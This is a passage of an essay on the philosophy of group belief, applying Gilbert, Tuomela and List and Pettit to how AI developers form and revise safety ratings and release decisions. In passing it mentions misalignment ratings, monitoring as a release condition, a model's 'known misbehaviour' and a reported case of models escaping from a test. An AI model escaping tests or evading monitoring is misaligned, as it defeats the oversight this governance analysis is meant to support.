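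It's fair to reply that a group needn't resemble a person in every respect. But if group belief is a separate kind of thing, we can't assume that it should respond to evidence as a person's belief should.

### Lies told by a group

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that Gilbert's account can't distinguish a group's belief from its lies. In one example, the directors of a tobacco company all know that smoking causes disease. To protect sales, they jointly agree that the company's position is that smoking is harmless, and they print this in every advertisement. They have met all of Gilbert's conditions, so on her account the company believes that smoking is harmless, though most people would say it is lying.

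In a second example, the managers of an oil company agree to describe the chemicals they are using on a spill as safe, without caring whether this is true. They have no opinion to hide, so they aren't lying. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls such indifference to the truth "bullshit", and Gilbert's conditions don't distinguish it from belief either.

The tobacco directors may never have discussed the truth together. Each could have known it separately, and Gilbert herself insists that private agreement doesn't amount to a group belief. This weakens a defence her supporters might offer, that the directors first committed themselves to the truth and then to concealing it, so the company's real belief is the first one. The defence also doesn't help with the oil company, whose managers had no earlier view.

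Joint commitment still explains why a director's colleagues would probably accuse her of betraying them if she told a newspaper the truth, just as Priya's might accuse her. People who maintain a lie together seem to owe one another much the same things as people who hold a belief together. So the theory may describe what it takes to have an agreed line, but may need something more to distinguish belief from pretence.

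### Two repairs and their limits

Adding a requirement that each member believe what the group believes would deal with the tobacco company case, but it would also bring back the condition that Gilbert set out to remove. Karen could then no longer speak for Joe about the weather.

Townsend changes what the members commit themselves to. A person can commit herself to having a belief, perhaps because it would make her happier, and still not have it, and Townsend thinks the same is true of groups. He proposes that people collectively believe something when they are jointly committed to it "as true", meaning that they have settled together whether it is true. The tobacco directors settled only whether the belief would be good for business. Townsend accepts that Roz and Mark probably don't qualify either, because they weren't really trying to settle anything about war.

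Townsend does count the alliance, and this shows where his repair needs more work. The delegates discussed whether the bombing was effective, but each arrived wanting a particular answer for unrelated reasons. Suppose the tobacco directors meet. One asks whether the medical evidence is conclusive, another says it's less clear than people claim, and the rest eagerly agree. Their conversation has the same form as the alliance's. If only one of the groups has settled a question and the other has staged a discussion, the difference must lie in something the members privately think, and Townsend's formula doesn't specify what.

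Another repair supplies such a condition by counting a joint commitment as belief only if each member who decides for the group thinks the procedure they used is likely to produce a true answer. They needn't believe the answer itself. The tobacco directors fail this test because they chose their procedure to get a false answer. A hiring committee that settles on everybody's second choice passes if its members think voting is a good way to find the best candidate, but not if they only want to avoid a quarrel. Groups can still fool themselves under this condition, since members can be wrong about their procedure.

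The condition also answers the objection that groups can believe at will. People can't simply decide to think a procedure is reliable, so a group can't simply decide to believe something. A group can choose a procedure whose outcome it foresees, but a person can similarly choose to read a book she knows will persuade her.

A drawback of this view is that groups have far fewer beliefs than Gilbert supposed. Priya surely didn't think agreeing with Ruth on the way out of a pub was a good way to detect cheating, so the quiz team never believed its rivals cheated. Groups will also seldom believe what their members don't, because someone who trusts the procedure has a reason to trust its result, although she may think it went wrong this time.

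The condition also leaves unclear when a group has given up a belief. Suppose a committee of fourteen reaches a conclusion by a method they all trust, and a year later one member privately decides the method is useless. If all fourteen must keep trusting the method, that member has ended the committee's belief without anyone else knowing, although Gilbert said no member could do so alone. If they had to trust it only at the start, the committee can still believe its conclusion after all fourteen have lost faith in the method, as long as nobody brings it up. A defender of the condition could require only that most members keep trusting the method, but then whether the group still believes its conclusion would again depend on counting what its members privately think.

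## Where do accounts of group belief fit safety assessments, and where do they fail?

Ruth, Tom and Priya all had an equal say in what their quiz team believed, whereas most of Anthropic's thousands of employees have no say in its safety ratings. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela based an objection to Gilbert's account on this kind of difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with IBM, which can believe that its profits have fallen although nobody on the assembly line has expressed any readiness to commit the company to that view. Gilbert could reply that only IBM's directors are jointly committed, and that a convention makes their belief the company's. But then the convention determines whose agreement counts, rather than the joint commitment.

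### Authorised members and group agents

Tuomela (1992) gives authority a central place in *Group beliefs*. In his main sense of group belief, a group holds a view when its "operative members", those in the right positions, jointly accept it as the group's while acting in those positions. The other members then accept the view tacitly, or at least ought to.

The operative members accept the view but need not believe it, so an executive can sign a rating of "moderate" to keep the company insured while privately thinking the risk is low. Tuomela distinguishes this from "merely factual" group belief, which depends only on what the members personally think. He can therefore say that in June Larkfield's official belief about L2 was "low" even though most of its analysts believed "moderate".

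Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a sufficiently organised group can be an agent in its own right, whose judgements are whatever its procedures produce. In *Collective Wisdom*, List contrasts such groups with a random crowd of pedestrians, which has no way to form a judgement. The procedure could be a vote, rules for discussion or any other means of issuing a joint report, as in expert panels and policy advisory committees.

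Someone applying Tuomela's account to OpenAI would look first at the chief executive or delegate, who makes the final decision. List and Pettit would also ask how the Safety Advisory Group combines its members' opinions, because a different method could change the recommendation to the chief executive even if nobody had changed their mind.

### The voting paradox

Suppose three reviewers at Larkfield must decide whether the company can release a new model. They agree that release is acceptable if, and only if, the monitoring works and the model's known misbehaviour is minor.

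| | Monitoring works | Misbehaviour is minor | Release is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's opinions are inconsistent, even though each reviewer's are consistent. Release is acceptable if the reviewers vote on monitoring and misbehaviour and draw the conclusion from the results, but not if they vote directly on release. *Judgment aggregation* (List, 2012) traces the puzzle to a 1986 article by Kornhauser and Sager about courts. In a court of three judges, one majority may find that a defendant had a duty not to do something, and another that he did it, although only one judge thinks he is liable.

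The choice of procedure also determines which new evidence changes the group's conclusion. Suppose A stops believing that the monitoring works. Only B now thinks it does, so the result of voting on the two premises changes from "acceptable" to "not acceptable". The direct vote was already two to one against release and is now three to none, so its result does not change.

The reviewers gave four "yes" answers about monitoring and misbehaviour. Losing any one of them would reverse the result of voting on premises but would not change the result of the direct vote. Good news changes only the direct vote. If B decides that the misbehaviour is minor after all, the direct vote becomes two to one in favour of release, while voting on premises still gives "acceptable".

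The direct vote also makes the refusal hard to challenge. According to List, Pettit considers consistency essential for outsiders to contest a group's decisions and for the group to justify them. Larkfield's minutes would record that the monitoring works, that the misbehaviour is minor and that release is unacceptable. An engineer who wanted to reverse the decision couldn't tell from the minutes what she had to fix. She would have to ask B and C separately, and they would give different answers.

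In this example a direct vote is the more cautious procedure, but that depends on the structure of the argument. Suppose release is acceptable if the model is too weak to do harm or if the safeguards would stop it. A believes only that the model is too weak, B believes only that the safeguards work, and C believes neither. A direct vote now permits release by two to one, although a majority rejects each reason. If A then learns that the model is strong enough to do harm, the vote goes two to one against release. METR's agreement with Anthropic about misalignment was similarly fragile, because it depended mainly on the models' limited abilities.

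### Avoiding the paradox

In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can solve this problem in general. Their theorem covers any group that has to judge two separate claims and a third that combines them. It shows that no rule can do all of the following:

- work for every consistent set of opinions the members might hold
- always produce a complete and consistent set of judgements
- settle each claim in the same way, using only the members' opinions on that claim
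- give every member equal weight

Voting on the premises breaks the third condition, because the reviewers' opinions on release no longer settle whether release is acceptable.

Letting one person decide, which List calls a "degenerate" solution, gives up equal weight but makes the company's judgements consistent if that person's are. OpenAI's final decisions avoid the paradox this way. Anthropic doesn't put its ratings to a vote either. The paradox could still affect the advice the deciders receive, and it could affect Google DeepMind's councils. Without a published voting rule, outsiders can't work out which changes of opinion would reverse a council's decision.

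The paradox also can't arise in a kind of group List describes, where the members can stand in a row so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. If Larkfield's reviewers differed only in how cautious they were, they could stand in order of caution and their majority votes would be consistent. But a company usually wants reviewers who know about different faults, and such reviewers are more likely to produce the pattern in the table.

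Requiring a majority of more than two thirds would also prevent this kind of contradiction, but at the risk of stalemate. With three reviewers, that means unanimity, so A, B and C would have no collective view on monitoring, misbehaviour or release. On a panel of fourteen, ten members would have to agree, and any five could block a judgement. In a stalemate, whether the old conclusion stood would depend on whether the panel needed the majority to keep it or to withdraw it.

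Groups whose members largely agree have little to fear from the paradox. The FDA's committee on Makena voted 15 to 0 on one question, had 13 members on the winning side of another and 14 on the winning side of a third. Even if a different person stood apart from the majority each time, the number who agreed with all three results was at least

15 − 0 − 2 − 1 = 12

If these members held consistent opinions, the committee's three answers were consistent too.

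### The order of decisions

Organisations often settle related questions months apart. In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, List (2002; journal version 2004) studied how earlier decisions constrain later ones. In one of his examples, three ministers all oppose a tax rise. If they vote on taxes first, they reject the rise and must later reject some spending that most of them want. If they vote on spending first, they approve three increases, each by two votes to one, which commits them to the tax rise they all oppose.

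Larkfield's reviewers could have the same problem. Suppose they vote against release in January and decide in February that the monitoring works. In March, A and C think the misbehaviour is minor, but if the board agreed, release would be acceptable, which contradicts the January decision. If the earlier decisions stand, the board has to record that the misbehaviour is serious, which only B believes. If the board had voted on monitoring and misbehaviour first, it would have approved the release.

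Whoever sets the agenda can therefore influence the result without changing anyone's mind. Members also have a reason to misstate their opinions. For example, B thinks the monitoring works, but if the board votes on premises, he can block the release by saying it doesn't. A single executive can avoid order effects by holding consistent opinions and accepting what follows from them, but List shows that a group can be subject to them even if all its members are perfectly consistent.

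List's rule that earlier decisions take priority would be very bad for revising safety assessments. Suppose Larkfield records that a release is acceptable, and six months later all three reviewers find that the monitoring has failed. The earlier verdict implies that the monitoring works, so under this rule the board would have to reject its own new finding. List also mentions the opposite rule, under which a group accepts the new judgement and revises whatever conflicts with it. Safety assessments need a rule close to this, at least for questions of fact.

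Nobody would knowingly write the first rule into a safety policy, but people can follow it without noticing, as seems to have happened with the Nimrod safety case. List finds the rule most plausible where the law requires respect for earlier decisions, or where reversing them would be too expensive or make the group lose credibility. The last two pressures are strong for a company with a product on sale.

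### Whose consent a revision needs

Gilbert, Tuomela, and List and Pettit based their accounts mostly on everyday conversations, courts, governments and imagined firms, not on research inside AI companies. Andersen used episodes from the history of science. Any comparison with real organisations has to rely on published policies, outside reviews and accident inquiries, all written for other purposes.

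Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August 2026 even though senior people disagreed about the change. So the old rating can't have rested on a joint commitment among all its employees that required everyone's consent to end.

Under Gilbert's reply about IBM, the only parties to the assessment would be the two officials who approve a Risk Report. Anthropic's policy doesn't cover disagreement between them, but her account implies that the old rating stands until both agree to drop it. The August dispute would test this only if the two officials took opposite sides, and the fact that senior people disagreed doesn't show that these two did.

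Staff turnover is a bigger problem for Gilbert. Of the 24 people named on EFSA's 2016 statement about bisphenol A, 18 were not named on the 2023 opinion that replaced its limit. EFSA presumably didn't ask them all to release it from the old position, and nobody would think it had to. Tuomela can explain this easily, because on his account authority belongs to positions and the current members can use it. Gilbert can say that everyone who joins such a panel agrees to let its future members speak for it, but then she is relying on much the same kind of authority as Tuomela.

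### Silence, contracts and careers

People in organisations do keep quiet about their doubts. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed with launching Challenger, none of Thiokol's engineers spoke. One explanation, from Gilbert's account, is that they would have wronged their colleagues by contradicting the company's position while speaking for the company. But their managers had just overruled them and NASA was a major customer, so fear for their jobs or the contract would also explain the silence.

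The two explanations differ over what an employee may say. Gilbert's account permits a Larkfield analyst to tell a journalist, "Personally, I think the risk is moderate," if she reveals nothing else. If she instead publishes a confidential test result without comment, she may well have broken her contract, even if she agrees with the company's rating.

OpenAI's account of why it dismissed three safety researchers is closer to the second case. Its phrase "breach of trust" could describe a broken contract, although it also sounds like the sort of rebuke that interests Gilbert. The researchers' own explanation of the dismissals also makes sense without a joint commitment.

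Cotra's practice of writing in a personal capacity, and not for METR, fits Gilbert's account well, but many employers also ask this of staff who publish their opinions. A researcher could separate the two explanations by studying people who have left a company and are free to talk. If they still felt they owed their former colleagues some restraint, fear of dismissal couldn't be the reason, though friendship might be. The researcher could also ask the colleagues who stayed whether they felt personally let down or thought only that someone had broken a rule.

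Even where a joint commitment exists, it may not restrain people for long. Andersen and her colleague Hanne Andersen argue that small groups can dissolve such commitments rather easily, because a change in circumstances often lets a member break one without risking rebuke. For example, after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test, an Anthropic employee could surely question her own company's tests without anyone calling her disloyal. People have no such occasion when evidence builds up gradually. If the Andersens are right, joint commitments would protect a conclusion better against many small warnings, like the damage to the shuttle's O-rings, than against one dramatic incident.

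### Are outsiders readier to dissent?

After the second 737 MAX crash, the Chinese and European regulators grounded the aircraft before the American regulator, which had certified it, did. This fits Gilbert's claim that outsiders are freer to challenge a group's conclusion, but the foreign regulators were also willing to act on weaker evidence, and that alone might explain why they grounded it first.

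Outsiders may be freer to speak, but insiders often learn of a problem first. The best-known objections to the shuttle's O-rings came from engineers at Thiokol and NASA, whereas QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod, didn't prevent a bad safety case. An outsider can also object to a revision as easily as to the old conclusion. EFSA replaced its own limit on bisphenol A, and the European Medicines Agency, an outsider to that decision, opposed the new one.

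METR could in principle help decide between Gilbert's explanation of outsiders' success and Andersen's, which relies on outsiders' different training. METR isn't a party to Anthropic's internal commitments, so Gilbert would expect it to dissent freely. But its staff work on the same problems as Anthropic's researchers and move in the same circles, so on Andersen's explanation they might share some of their blind spots. METR has harshly criticised Anthropic's arguments but accepted its overall risk ratings. That record is consistent with both explanations, and also with the ratings being right.

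### When the public statement is the more confident one

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that its research had not yet doubled in pace, and it sounded surer of this than in its private report. The public statement may look like a case of Lackey's problem, in which a group asserts something it doesn't believe.

But the two versions are compatible. The public version gave the company's best estimate and left out most of the doubt, so it expressed part of the company's view.

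Accounts of group belief fit such cases poorly because most of them treat a group as either accepting a claim or not. List admits that his own yes-or-no model is better suited to questions about what a group should do than to questions of fact, and he suggests extending it to degrees of confidence, which safety ratings require. If both documents went through the same approval, identifying who had authority doesn't settle which one better represents the company. Knowing which version Anthropic relied on when it planned its security would help more.

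### Panels and signatures

Joint commitment fits best where a panel has to write one statement that all its members can endorse, as the American panel on ulcers did in 1994. According to Andersen, the chair of its planning committee had to be a respected doctor who was not a strong advocate on the topic, and the fourteen panel members were similarly neutral. They deliberated in private. If a member had later told the press that the panel never really supported its statement, the others would have had good reason to feel betrayed.

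Andersen mentions a similar arrangement at the European Mathematical Society. Its ethics committee drafted a code of practice, and a council of about 100 delegates approved it. Members can send comments, and the society apparently considers revising the code every three years. Most members never negotiated the text, but they had representatives and a regular chance to object, so it is plausible to call the code their joint view.

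Unlike a joint endorsement, a release approval by OpenAI's chief executive doesn't depend on whether the advisers have agreed to stand behind it, and the chief executive can withdraw it without asking them. Employees' jobs require them to respect the decision. Tuomela describes executive decisions like this better than Gilbert does. He also explains why the eight worried analysts at Larkfield couldn't change its rating, whereas eight members of a fourteen-person panel could at least refuse to sign the next statement.

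Some bodies combine joint commitment with delegated authority. The members of a Google DeepMind council may well negotiate a common view and feel bound by it, but their decision counts because the company gave them the power to make it. If the company dissolved the council and gave its powers to one executive, that executive could replace the decision without the former members' consent.

An entire industry is less likely than a single developer to have a group belief of either kind. Andersen discusses the philosopher Brad Wray, who thinks a group can have a view beyond its members' opinions only if those members depend on one another's work to reach a common goal. A single developer's testers, drafters and executives depend on one another in this way, but rival developers mostly don't. So "the AI industry believes its models are safe" can probably mean only that most developers think so.

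### Committing to a method

Gilbert's account becomes more useful for large organisations if members commit to a method rather than to each result. Scientists, for example, might jointly commit to publishing their evidence and submitting it to review. A biologist could then recognise a finding as her field's consensus while doubting it herself, because she committed only to respecting how the field reaches its conclusions. Similarly, an employee who accepts her company's procedure for rating risk could recognise a rating as the company's while doubting it herself.

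This would make revision much easier. If new evidence goes through the agreed method and gives a different result, that result replaces the old conclusion without anyone having to cancel a commitment. An analyst who reports an awkward test result is doing what she promised. The idea also removes much of the conflict that Andersen sees between standing by a shared belief and sharing evidence against it.

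Commitment to a method can help an organisation change its view without bringing it into agreement with others, as EFSA's work on bisphenol A shows. Following a protocol written in advance led EFSA's scientists to replace the agency's own limit. But the German institute and the European Medicines Agency rejected the result because they had different standards for what counts as harm.

The method may also exclude evidence. The Philosophers' Magazine describes a jury whose members all privately think a defendant is guilty because of hearsay, which the court's rules don't allow them to count. The jury can properly find him innocent. Larkfield could set aside the results from May because its rules require proper volunteers and the analyst did the test herself. That may be sensible for a few weeks. But on a widely held view, something counts as a group's reason only if the members jointly accept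 it as one, or would. A company whose rules let it keep setting aside such results might then never have a reason of its own to revise its rating, however worried its analysts were.

A commitment to a method can also be too vague to settle the decision. Reviewers A, B and C could all sincerely promise to decide by majority vote and still disagree about whether to release the model, because they never agreed whether to vote on the release or on the reasons for it. If they make that choice after they know each other's opinions, they are in effect choosing the result. The same is true of rules about who may reopen a conclusion and what evidence counts, and a company can change those rules too. Anthropic's board can approve a new version of its policy without the consent of the employees who worked under the old one, so any commitment the staff have to the method doesn't stop the company from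 replacing it.
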